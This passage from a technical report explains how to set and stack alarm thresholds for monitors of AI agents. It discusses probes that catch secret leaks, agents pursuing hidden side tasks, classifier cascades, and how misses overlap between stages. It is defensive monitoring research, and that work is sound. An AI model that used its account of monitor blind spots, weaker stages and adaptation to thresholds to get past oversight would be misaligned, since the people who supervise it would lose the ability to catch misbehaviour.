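| 0.01% (extrapolated) | 71% | 53% |

At a 0.01% false positive rate, the company would miss 29 positives a day according to one model and 47 according to the other. We can't tell from the measured points which model is right, and the points are themselves uncertain because they are based on 5 and 25 false alarms.

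### Fitting the tail of the benign scores

A model of the ROC curve predicts sensitivity at a given false positive rate, but not which threshold will produce that rate. For that, the company can model the highest benign scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, shows that under fairly general conditions the scores above a high cut-off approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If λ is the share of benign scores above the cut-off u, the false positive rate at a higher threshold t is:

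false positive rate = λ × (1 + ξ × (t − u) / σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how far the scores spread above the cut-off, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is 0, the tail is exponential and the formula becomes λ × e^(−(t − u)/σ). A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means the scores have an upper limit.

Suppose the company has 10,000 benign scores on a logit scale. Of these, 200 are above a cut-off of 3, and the fit gives σ = 0.8 and ξ = 0. A false positive rate of 0.01% then requires a threshold of 3 + 0.8 × ln(200) = 7.2. But with 200 scores, the standard error of ξ is about 0.07. If the true ξ were 0.14 and σ were unchanged, the false positive rate at this threshold would be 0.038%, almost four times the target.

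*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such fits can be misleading. Zhou scored the toxicity of language models' outputs and compared one model with and without noise added to its input. With 100 scores above the cut-off in each condition, the noise appeared to raise the tail-shape estimate ξ from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fits passed a goodness-of-fit test. With 15 times as many prompts, the two estimates were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916. Zhou requires at least 500 scores above the cut-off and checks that ξ stays nearly the same when the cut-off moves by two percentiles.

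Even these larger estimates were wrong, because the toxicity scores were probabilities and many clustered just below 1. After Zhou converted them to logits, ξ was close to zero or slightly negative. Monitors that return probabilities need the same conversion. The method is poorly suited to a prompted monitor that outputs round numbers, because the distribution is meant for continuous scores.

Choosing the cut-off involves a compromise. *Bayesian threshold selection for extremal models using measures of surprise* (2013) explains that the generalised Pareto model holds exactly only in the limit as the cut-off rises, but a higher cut-off leaves fewer scores to fit. Some distributions also approach the limit slowly. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, study the corresponding problem for very low false negative rates. They find that methods based only on the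 ranking of N cases can't give useful guarantees for rates far below 1/N, so guarantees at those rates require an assumption about the tail. Their guarantee excludes log-normal scores, and they call their analysis an optimistic scenario.

The company can check a fit on held-out data. If it has 20,000 benign trajectories, it can split them in half, and it should keep all runs of a task in the same half. It can then fit the tail on one half and set a threshold for a rate of 0.1%, which should produce about 10 alarms on the other half. Between 4 and 17 alarms would be compatible with the prediction. The check is much weaker at 0.01%, where the company expects one alarm and even three would not be strong evidence against the fit. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), which uses the method to detect unusual data, notes that the method can in principle reach rates below 1/N but tests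 it only at 1% and 0.1%. Gao avoids extrapolation and sets no threshold when the data can't support one.

### When the highest-scoring benign cases are different

Both kinds of extrapolation assume that the most suspicious benign cases are more extreme versions of the moderately suspicious ones. Suppose instead that one benign trajectory in 5,000 is a security test in which an agent has permission to try to break into the company's own systems. If 90% of these tests score above the threshold of 7.2, they add 0.018 percentage points to the false positive rate. The company would get about 280 false alarms a day instead of the 100 it planned for.

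The fitted tail would not reveal the problem. The company's 10,000 benign trajectories would contain about two security tests, with a 14% chance of none, and two scores out of 200 hardly affect the fit. The held-out check at 0.1% would produce only about 12 alarms instead of the expected 10. A line through the company's ROC points at 1% and 5% would not reveal the problem either, because security tests account for very few of the false alarms at those rates.

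In Gao's results, a monitor that reads the visible text of the agent's task raised two false alarms at the 5% setting, both on tasks in the messaging program Slack. Its false alarm rate was 14% on benign Slack cases and 2.7% on benign cases overall, but two alarms are too few to show that false alarms are concentrated in Slack tasks.

Reading the highest-scoring benign trajectories can reveal such a group, and the company can then measure it separately. Enrichment does help with the false positive rate here, because the company can collect extra benign cases from the group. If the monitor flagged 45 of 50 security tests, the exact interval for that group would be 78% to 97%. The group makes up 1 in 5,000 trajectories, so it would contribute 0.016% to 0.019% to the overall false positive rate. This estimate is more precise than thousands of ordinary trajectories could provide, but the company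 still has to know that the group exists and how common it is.

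## How should the alarm threshold be set?

The company's monitor has so far run with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, but the company could choose any other point on the ROC curve. To choose one, it could weigh the burden of a review against the harm of a miss, set a maximum false positive rate, or flag as many trajectories as its reviewers have time to read. On the same scores, one of these rules can flag thirty times as many trajectories as another. Where the company has not measured the sensitivity, the examples below take it from the binormal curve, so the sensitivities at very low false positive rates are extrapolations.

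### Weighing the cost of a review against the cost of a miss

Suppose a review costs 5 dollars and prevents a loss of 50,000 dollars if the trajectory is positive. For a trajectory with probability p of being positive, not flagging costs p × 50,000 dollars on average. Flagging costs 5 dollars either way, so it is the cheaper choice when:

p > cost of a review / cost of a miss = 5 / 50,000 = 0.01%

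*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the usual form of this threshold, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of a miss. The two forms agree if C_FN is the extra cost of missing a positive instead of catching it. That is 49,995 dollars, because catching it also takes a review. Elkan warns that people often measure such costs from inconsistent baselines. For example, a well-known dataset of German loan applicants lists a cost of 0 for refusing a bad customer and 1 for refusing a good one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases.

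Dividing the threshold odds by the prior odds converts the rule into a threshold on the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio > (5 / 49,995) × (9,999 / 1) = 1

The company should therefore flag every trajectory whose score is more probable among positives than among benign trajectories. On the binormal curve, this threshold has a false positive rate of 3.0% and a sensitivity of 93.5%. Reviewers would get about 30,000 flags a day, three times as many as before, but reviews and misses together would cost about $470,000 a day instead of $550,000.

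The result depends heavily on the inputs. The likelihood ratio would have to exceed 3 if prevalence were a third as high, or 10 if reviewers usually arrived too late and prevented only a tenth of the loss.

*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that this rule requires calibrated probabilities. The alternative is to try many thresholds on labelled cases and keep the one with the lowest total cost. On an enriched test set, the company has to weight each error by the number of daily cases it represents. Each of its 500 test positives represents 0.2 positives a day, so missing one counts as 0.2 × 50,000 = 10,000 dollars a day. Each of its 500 benign cases represents about 2,000 trajectories a day, so a false alarm on one also counts as 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 dollars a day.

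### Limiting the false positive rate

Researchers who test agent monitors usually fix the false positive rate instead. *Back to Basics* (2026), which studies monitors for agents that may be pursuing a hidden side task, sets its threshold on benign trajectories because human time is limited. This is the Neyman-Pearson approach, which maximises sensitivity while keeping the false positive rate at or below a limit α. For a given monitor, the best threshold is the lowest one that keeps the rate within that limit, and it can be found without costs, prevalence or calibrated probabilities.

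If the threshold is simply the lowest one that no more than a share α of the benign test cases exceed, the true false positive rate will often be above α. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold this way on each one for a limit of 5%. The rate measured on a sample is about as likely to be too low as too high, so only about half of the thresholds had a true false positive rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

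Their own method sets aside n benign cases that played no part in training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the kth score as the threshold. The monitor flags only scores above it. The true false positive rate exceeds α only if at least k of the n scores lie below the ideal threshold, the one with a rate of exactly α. Each score has a chance of 1 − α of doing so, which gives a binomial probability:

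v(k) = sum, for j from k to n, of C(n, j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)

Tong and colleagues use the smallest k for which v(k) is at most a tolerance δ, such as 5%. The formula holds for any distribution of scores. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) still uses the method, with defaults of 10% for both α and δ.

Suppose the company, which has n = 500, sets α to 1% and δ to 5%. The method gives k = 499, so only one benign test case may score above the threshold, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% is 4.0%. With the obvious method, five cases could score above it, and the chance would be 62%. The stricter threshold reduces sensitivity from 90% to about 84%. The loss would be much smaller with 50,000 benign trajectories, because about 460 of them, or 0.92%, could score above the threshold.

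The same method can limit misses instead. Tong and colleagues applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where a miss is worse than a false alarm. Only 60 of their 6,365 observations preceded a killing. A company could cap its monitor's miss rate this way, but the guarantee would apply only to positives like those in its test set.

The method assumes that cases are independent and come from the same distribution as deployment. A limit on false alarms also doesn't guarantee that the monitor catches anything. At a 5% limit, one probe Gao tested caught only 2 of 38 positives, and another, with an AUROC of 0.92, caught none.

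### Flagging the top k

If reviewers can read 1,000 trajectories a day, the company can flag the 1,000 with the highest scores. The threshold then depends on traffic. The table assumes that prevalence stays at 1 in 10,000.

| Trajectories a day | Share flagged | False positive rate | Sensitivity | True alarms | False alarms | Missed positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.5% | 0.49% | 87% | 17 | 983 | 3 |
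| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.092% | 81% | 81 | 919 | 19 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.042% | 77% | 154 | 846 | 46 |

A rule that always fills the reviewers' quota raises the threshold as traffic grows. When traffic doubles from one million to two million, the reviewers' workload stays the same, but the number of missed positives more than doubles. On days with less traffic, the threshold falls and reviewers read weaker cases.

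The company can't know which trajectories are in a day's top 1,000 until the day is over. To respond sooner, it could use the threshold that would have produced 1,000 flags on a typical recent day, but the number of flags would then vary from day to day.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) found that papers at three major machine learning conferences relied mostly on top-k measures or a single fixed threshold. They argue for evaluating forecasts across thresholds and base rates instead. A top-k result can be particularly misleading on an enriched test set, because the top 500 cases are half of the company's test set, while its reviewers will see only the top 0.1% of traffic.

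### When the rules disagree

With the figures above, the cost rule produces 30,000 flags a day and the capacity rule produces 1,000. A trajectory just below the capacity threshold has a likelihood ratio of about 47 and a 0.47% chance of being positive. Reviewing it would cost 5 dollars and prevent an average loss of about 230 dollars. If the company's cost estimates are right, it should hire more reviewers.

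The capacity rule can also flag too much. If the loss from a miss were only 500 dollars, a review would pay off only when the probability of misbehaviour was above 1%, and many of the 1,000 reviews would cost more than they saved. *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) describes how to build a resource limit into a cost-based threshold. A simple version is to flag the highest-scoring trajectories until the reviewers run out of time or the next review would cost more than it is expected to save.

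The rules also respond differently to change. The table shows what happens to the score threshold if the company reapplies each rule with correct inputs.

| Change | Cost rule | False positive limit | Capacity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic doubles with the same mix | Same threshold, twice as many flags | Same threshold, twice as many flags | Higher threshold, same number of flags |
| Misbehaviour becomes ten times as common | Lower | Same | Slightly higher |
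| A miss becomes more expensive | Lower | Same | Same |
| Harmless work starts to look more suspicious | Higher | Higher | Higher |

A false positive limit is useful when the company can't estimate losses or prevalence, but choosing the limit still implies a judgement about costs. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is about 44. If reviews cost 5 dollars each and prevalence is 1 in 10,000, that threshold would be the cheapest choice only if a miss cost about 1,100 dollars.

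### Thresholds that maximise accuracy or F1

As Elkan explains, a classifier that maximises accuracy flags a case when its probability of being positive is above 0.5. On a balanced test set, this means a likelihood ratio above 1, which is also the threshold from the cost rule. The two match by coincidence, because a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a review and benign trajectories are about 10,000 times as common as positives. If a long trajectory took an hour to read and the review cost 50 dollars, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 10 to justify a review. The accuracy threshold would then lead to about 26,000 unnecessary reviews a day, costing 1.3 million dollars, to prevent seven more losses worth 350,000 dollars in total.

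Choosing the threshold that maximizes F1 on the test set has a similar problem. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold is half the highest achievable F1. The company's monitor can reach an F1 of about 0.95 on the balanced test set, so the best threshold there is 0.476. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a trajectory at this threshold has a 0.009% chance of being positive. The monitor would raise about 32,000 false alarms a day, and its F1 would fall to about 0.006.

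Maximising F1 at the deployment prevalence would lead to the opposite error, setting the threshold too high. Extending the binormal curve far beyond the data gives a best F1 of about 0.7, at a threshold of 35%. The monitor would raise only about nine false alarms a day but miss around 40 positives, at a cost of 2 million dollars. A 35% threshold makes sense if a miss costs about twice as much as a false alarm, but here a miss costs 10,000 times as much.

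Lipton and colleagues describe two further oddities of maximising F1. First, whether to flag a case with a probability of 0.1 depends on the other cases in the batch. It should be flagged if it has the highest probability, but not if all the others have a probability of 0.5. Second, if a classifier gives every case the same score, flagging everything maximises F1. On a balanced test set, a useless monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67.

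### Many scores for each trajectory

All three rules need a threshold for the unit that triggers a response. If the monitor scores each call separately and a single flag stops the agent, false alarms add up over a trajectory, as they do in auto mode. Gao calculates that, with independent errors, a 5% false-alarm rate grows to 22.6% over 5 chances to raise an alarm, 40.1% over 10 and 64.2% over 20. Without independence, the rate over n chances can be anywhere from 5% to n × 5%, capped at 100%.

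Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured the difference. In his experiments, one agent holds a secret, such as a software deployment credential, and is told not to share it. A second agent asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds. Before each of the first agent's calls to its model, a probe uses the model's activations to predict whether the output will reveal the secret. Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of calls in harmless control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret, would exceed it.

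With Qwen3-32B as the first agent, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls in the test episodes (82%) and flagged 5.5% of calls in the 51 episodes where the agent never leaked. It raised at least one alarm in 30 of those 51 episodes (59%). The median episode had 23 scored calls, so if flags were independent, a 5% rate would have produced an alarm in about 69% of episodes. The observed share was lower because flags clustered in the same episodes.

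Raghav then looked for a threshold that would flag only about 5% of leak-free episodes. The table shows the results per episode, where a leaking episode counts as caught if the probe raised an alarm no later than the first leak.

| Threshold | Leaking episodes caught | Non-leaking episodes flagged | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of control calls | 33 of 38 (87%) | 30 of 51 (59%) | 1.5 |
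| About 5% of non-leaking episodes | 10 of 38 (26%) | 2 of 51 (4%) | 6.7 |

At the first threshold, an episode with an alarm was hardly more likely to contain a leak than one picked at random. The 26% at the stricter threshold is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 3% to 58%, and Raghav chose that threshold using the test episodes. When he set a per-episode threshold using the probe's training episodes, it flagged 29% of non-leaking test episodes instead of about 5%. A probe tends to fit its training episodes unusually well, so its scores on benign training episodes are probably lower than on new benign episodes.

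To limit false alarms per trajectory, an operator can set the threshold using only the highest score from each benign trajectory. Gao does this with the order-statistic method. *E-valuator* (2025) also limits the chance of any false alarm over a trajectory, however many actions the agent takes. It uses one part of the calibration data to design the scores and a separate part to set the threshold, which avoids the problem Raghav found.

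### Thresholds by severity and response

A single threshold treats all misbehaviour as equally harmful. Anthropic has graded flagged coding sessions for harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file is a 0, deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. If these cause losses of $20, $50,000 and $50 million, and each review costs $5, the probability thresholds for review are 25%, 0.01% and 0.00001%.

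A very low probability threshold doesn't always require an extremely sensitive monitor, because severe misbehaviour may also be rarer. If source code leaks had a prevalence of 1 in 10 million, the likelihood-ratio threshold would be about 1, the same as for database deletions at 1 in 10,000. When a trajectory could contain several kinds of misbehaviour, the company can multiply the probability of each kind by the loss it would cause, and flag the trajectory if the sum exceeds the cost of a review.

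The threshold should also depend on what happens after a flag. A stronger response prevents more harm but does more damage when the alarm is false. Moving from one response to the next is worthwhile when:

p > extra cost of the response / (extra share of the loss prevented × loss)

The table applies this to a $50,000 loss. The costs and the shares of loss prevented are invented. Reviews now prevent only half the loss because they happen later.

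| Response | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Probability threshold | Likelihood-ratio threshold at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log for later searches | 0.01 dollars | 1% | 0.002% | 0.2 |
| Review the next day | 5 dollars | 50% | 0.02% | 2 |
| Page someone now | 100 dollars | 80% | 0.63% | 64 |
| Halt the agent | 500 dollars | 95% | 5.3% | 563 |

Each response to an alarm can also have its own capacity limit. An on-call engineer may be able to answer five pages a night, while a log can record every alarm.

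Claude Code's auto mode stops the agent only after repeated blocks. Anthropic writes that the mode's 0.4% false positive rate would be a serious usability problem on long tasks if every false alarm ended the session. Blocks are common enough for this to matter. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a team at one customer found at least one block in about 10% of its sessions since mid-May 2026. That figure includes justified blocks, but false alarms alone could produce it if each session had 26 harmless calls and errors were independent. Auto mode also varies the threshold by severity in a simple way, since file reads and edits within the project never reach the classifier.

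Raghav suggests a similar division, with a lenient threshold per call for sending cases to a reviewer and a strict threshold per episode for halting the agent. The reviewer should have different information from the probe. When he added a second detector that read the same input as text, and required both to agree before halting the agent, the best combination caught 9 of the 38 leaking episodes, while the probe alone caught 10. The thresholds for different review stages also affect one another, so the company has to set them together.

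### Re-setting the threshold after a change

A fixed threshold can produce more false alarms than intended when the tasks change. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false alarm limit on 100 benign cases, but they produced false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on 75 new ones. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of at least 18.7% would have been only about 0.2%. The new cases came from different tasks, so the method's guarantee did not apply.

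When the monitor changes, the company can run the new version on stored benign trajectories and recalculate the threshold. Even a small update requires this, because a score of 0.99 from the new version may be as common as 0.95 was from the old one. When the agent changes, the company needs new trajectories, because the stored ones show how the old agent worked. Longer tasks alone can push the share of benign trajectories flagged above its limit. If errors are independent across calls, a threshold that flags 5% of benign trajectories with 23 calls will flag almost 10% of those with 46.

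Changing what agents are allowed to do can also affect the false alarm rate. In some of Raghav's new episodes, the rule allowed the agent to share the secret, but the probe still flagged at least 97% of the disclosures made right after the agent read the secret. A company that started letting its agents exchange credentials would get many more false alarms at the same threshold.

The daily number of flags gives an early sign of such changes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the company expects 10,089 flags a day, and if trajectories were independent, chance would rarely move this by more than about 200. Almost all of the flags are false alarms, so a lasting rise to 12,000 would probably mean that benign traffic or the monitor had changed. At a very strict threshold, real misbehaviour makes up more of the flags, so a rise is harder to interpret.

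Reviewers should therefore read some of the new flags before anyone raises the threshold. Suppose the company runs the monitor at a false positive rate of 0.1% and gets about 1,080 flags a day, and misbehaviour then rises from 100 to 2,000 cases a day. Flags would rise to about 2,600 a day. If a program automatically raised the threshold to bring flags back to 1,080, the monitor would miss about 920 positives a day instead of 380. An agent that adapts to the monitor could cause further changes that the flag count doesn't reveal.

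Each time the company resets the threshold, it could also set it wrong. With a tolerance of 5% and fresh data every month, the chance that at least one of twelve thresholds exceeds its false positive limit is 46%. To keep the yearly risk below 5%, the company would need a monthly tolerance of about 0.4%, which requires more benign data or a higher threshold.

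## How does triage in stages change sensitivity and precision?

At its original threshold, the company's monitor flags 10,089 trajectories a day, of which 90 contain real misbehaviour. Instead of raising the threshold, the company can have a second monitor read the flagged trajectories and pass only the ones it also flags to human readers. The second monitor can be slow and expensive because it reads only 1% of the traffic. Anthropic's internal pipeline similarly puts automatic filters ahead of its human readers.

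### Two monitors in series

When a trajectory needs a flag from both stages, the rates multiply:

pipeline sensitivity = sensitivity of stage 1 × sensitivity of stage 2 among the positives that stage 1 flagged

pipeline false positive rate = false positive rate of stage 1 × false positive rate of stage 2 among the benign cases that stage 1 flagged

No later stage can recover a positive that the first one missed, so extra stages in series can only lower sensitivity. They can still greatly raise precision, because the precision of one stage is the prevalence among the cases it passes to the next. In the company's pipeline, the prevalence among cases reaching the second monitor is 0.89% instead of 0.01%.

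Suppose the second monitor also has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the two monitors' errors are independent, so the first monitor's result doesn't change the chance that the second flags a positive trajectory or the chance that it flags a benign one. The second monitor then flags 81 of the 90 positives and about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, for a precision of 45%. Equivalently, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9,999 by each monitor's likelihood ratio of 90 gives odds of 8,100 to 9,999.

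Precision is much lower if the second monitor often flags the same benign trajectories as the first. If it flags 10% of the first monitor's false alarms instead of 1%, 1,000 false alarms remain and precision is 7.5%. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 9.

### Why false alarms overlap

Some harmless tasks look suspicious to almost any monitor, so overlapping errors are normal. In the earlier example, system administration trajectories made up 5% of benign traffic, and the monitor flagged 20% of them and 1% of the rest, or 1.95% overall. Suppose a second monitor has the same rates, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's within each kind of task. The first stage passes on 9,999 benign system administration trajectories and 9,499 others. The second monitor flags 2,000 and 95 of these, respectively, or 10.7% of the false alarms it receives. Its false positive rate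 is over five times as high as on unfiltered traffic, only because the first stage has raised the share of system administration trajectories.

Even a weak correlation between two monitors' false alarms can let many more of them through the second stage. If both monitors have the same false positive rate f, and ρ is the correlation between their flags on benign trajectories, the second monitor flags a share f + ρ × (1 − f) of the first one's false alarms. With f at 1%, that share is 1% if there is no correlation and about 10% if the correlation is 0.09.

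In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested probes and prompted language models on user prompts that might ask for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts, but 14.1% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The probe they selected for further tests flagged 0.7% of the coding prompts and 6.7% of the security questions. If Flash read only prompts that the probe had flagged, many would be security questions, so its false positive rate could be far above 0.3%.

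The company should therefore compare adding a second stage with raising the threshold of the first. On the binormal curve, the first monitor alone catches 81% of positives at a false positive rate of 0.1%, or 81 true and 1,000 false alarms a day. If the two monitors' errors overlap, the two-stage pipeline gives the same numbers, so the second monitor would add nothing. If the errors are independent, the pipeline catches 81% at a false positive rate of 0.01%, where the first monitor alone would catch 71%. Both figures for the first monitor alone are extrapolations, and the true ones could be lower.

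### Flagging when either monitor flags

The company could also run both monitors on all traffic and flag a trajectory if either of them does. This parallel rule catches more positives and raises more false alarms:

rate for "either" = rate of monitor 1 + rate of monitor 2 − rate for "both"

The formula holds for sensitivity and for the false positive rate.

| Rule | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
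|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.89% |
| Both, independent errors | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| Both, second flags 10% of the first's false alarms | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| Either, independent errors | 99 | 19,898 | 0.50% |
| Either, with the same 10% overlap | 99 | 18,998 | 0.52% |

Misses can overlap too, usually because some positives are subtle enough to escape both monitors. On the company's 500 test positives, each monitor misses 50. If the errors were independent, about 5 positives would escape both monitors. If 20 escape both, the "both" rule catches 420 positives (84%) instead of 405 (81%), and the "either" rule catches 480 (96%) instead of 495 (99%). Overlapping misses therefore help a serial pipeline and hurt a parallel one, while overlapping false alarms have the opposite effect.

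Even with 20 shared misses, the "either" rule does better than lowering one monitor's threshold. With its threshold lowered to give a false positive rate of 2%, the first monitor alone would catch about 92% of positives. The "either" rule also suits monitors that look for different kinds of misbehaviour, since a monitor for data theft shouldn't have to confirm a case of test tampering.

The rules can be combined. Two monitors that use little compute can run in parallel as a first stage, with a third monitor that has the same rates checking everything either one flags. If all errors are independent, this pipeline catches 89 positives a day and raises about 200 false alarms.

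### Re-tuning the second stage on flagged traffic

A threshold that gives the second monitor a 1% false positive rate on the original test set can give 10% on flagged traffic. The second monitor's probabilities also need a new correction, because the first stage has raised the prevalence to 0.89%. At that prevalence, a calibrated score of 0.99 on the balanced test set means a probability of 47%, compared with 0.98% at the original prevalence.

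The new correction is valid only if the monitors' errors are independent. If benign trajectories that the first monitor wrongly flagged are ten times as likely to score around 0.99 as other benign trajectories, the true probability of misbehaviour at that score is about 8%. No choice of prevalence fixes this, because the likelihood ratio of the score has changed.

The company can avoid both problems by calibrating the second monitor on cases that the first one flagged. For the benign cases, it runs the first monitor on recent traffic and has people label a random sample of the flags. For the positives, it keeps the 450 test positives that the first monitor flagged and drops the other 50, which the second monitor would never receive.

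Testing the second monitor on flagged traffic also takes fewer trajectories than testing the whole pipeline on unfiltered traffic. If the second monitor keeps 90% of the positives, it can flag at most 0.81% of the first monitor's false alarms for half of the final flags to be correct. By the rule of three, about 370 benign trajectories from the flagged traffic would be enough to show that it meets this limit, provided it flags none of them. Reviewers would first have to remove the roughly three positives mixed in with them. Testing the whole pipeline on unfiltered traffic would take about 37,000 trajectories.

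Whenever the company changes the first monitor or its threshold, the second one receives a different mix of cases and needs re-tuning.

### Probes as a cheap first stage

The order of two stages doesn't affect which trajectories both would flag, but it does affect the cost. Putting the cheap stage first gives:

total cost = cost of stage 1 + share passed on × cost of stage 2

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used this formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, which studied how to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. Their second stage was a classifier as large as the model it protected. For the first stage, they tried smaller language models and several probes, which need little extra computation because they reuse activations the protected model has already computed. The best probe kept a running average of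 its scores across the text and used the highest value the average reached.

Anthropic keeps the real costs confidential, so the researchers assumed for illustration that this probe costs 0.1% as much as the protected model. If the probe sends 5% of prompts to the large classifier, the pipeline costs 5.1% as much as the protected model, about a twentieth of the cost of running the large classifier on every prompt. In the experiments, a first stage of this kind cut costs more than tenfold without significantly reducing performance, measured as the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic axis.

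Some two-stage pipelines did slightly better than the large classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors, which let a lenient first stage remove many prompts the large classifier would have wrongly flagged and few it would have correctly flagged. They warn that this gain on a fixed test set may not hold against attackers, who only need to get past the weaker model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested such pipelines on real traffic. Their classifiers block exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first version, the first stage was a language model that used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. By the formula, the first stage accounts for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10) = 77% of the compute, matching the paper's figure. Reducing the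 second stage's compute would have saved little, so the researchers replaced the first stage with a probe.

In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The table below compares three versions with Anthropic's previous system. The last column counts attacks by human testers that obtained harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions.

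| System | Cost relative to previous system | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier on all exchanges | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Small language model, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The refusal rate includes justified refusals, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic refused by mistake, and it does not measure precision. The last column is not a miss rate, and the lowest value comes from a single vulnerability. Part of the savings came from newer models and better engineering.

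In the version with two language models, the researchers set the second stage's threshold so that this stage would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, if it read all of them. The whole pipeline therefore flags at most 0.1%, because the first stage can only remove flags. The threshold may be stricter than necessary, since the first stage could remove some of the second stage's false alarms. Re-tuning the threshold on escalated exchanges would show how far the researchers could lower it.

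The final version keeps the probe's score after the first stage. It adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's and applies a threshold to the sum. On about 7,000 exchanges from attacks, the probe's scores were less correlated with the language model's than two language models' scores were with each other. This suggests that the probe and the language model have less overlap in their misses. It doesn't show how much their false alarms overlap, and the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

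Kramár and colleagues instead set two thresholds on the probe's score. Their pipeline clears prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the pipeline had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. These are shares of its test data rather than of live traffic, and the confidence intervals are wide.

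The upper threshold needs particular care when positives are rare. If 0.05% of the company's benign trajectories scored above it, 500 false alarms a day would skip the second monitor and go straight to reviewers. The company could instead drop the upper threshold and send every high-scoring trajectory to the second monitor.

A rule for choosing uncertain cases can also depend on enrichment. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. At a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of these and the best language model caught 55%. They also sent the cases whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. For most of the language models they tried, this combination did better than either method alone.

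Half of their test cases were positive, so the median score lay near the boundary between the classes. In the company's traffic, the median trajectory is clearly benign. Sending the middle 10% of scores to a second monitor would mean reviewing 100,000 trajectories a day, which on the binormal curve would include about one positive every five days. The company should send the highest-scoring trajectories instead.

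### Human reviewers as a stage

Human reviewers also miss positives and raise false alarms. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the first monitor's false alarms, they would report 100 harmless trajectories a day as misbehaviour, more than the 90 real cases in the queue.

Human sensitivity also depends on prevalence. In an artificial baggage-screening task by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people's miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible to this effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. One explanation, summarised in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, is that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner.

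A second automatic stage can therefore increase the number of positives that people find, even though it discards some. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of positives when about 1% of the cases they read are positive, and 10% when about half are. If they read everything the first monitor flags, they find 60% of 90 positives, or 54 a day. If they read only what an independent second monitor also flags, they find 90% of 81, or about 73 a day. These miss rates are illustrative, because searching an image is different from reading a transcript.

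The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including slower responses and pairs of searchers, but only one increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy, inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, also increased false alarms. A second reader helps most when misses are random. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost random, but that people were more likely to miss hard-to-see targets consistently. Subtle misbehaviour might likewise escape a second reading.

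Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a version of the feedback remedy with 290 users of a medical labelling platform, who looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images to be labelled. Users whose feedback images contained 50% cancerous cells missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms than users whose feedback images contained 20%.

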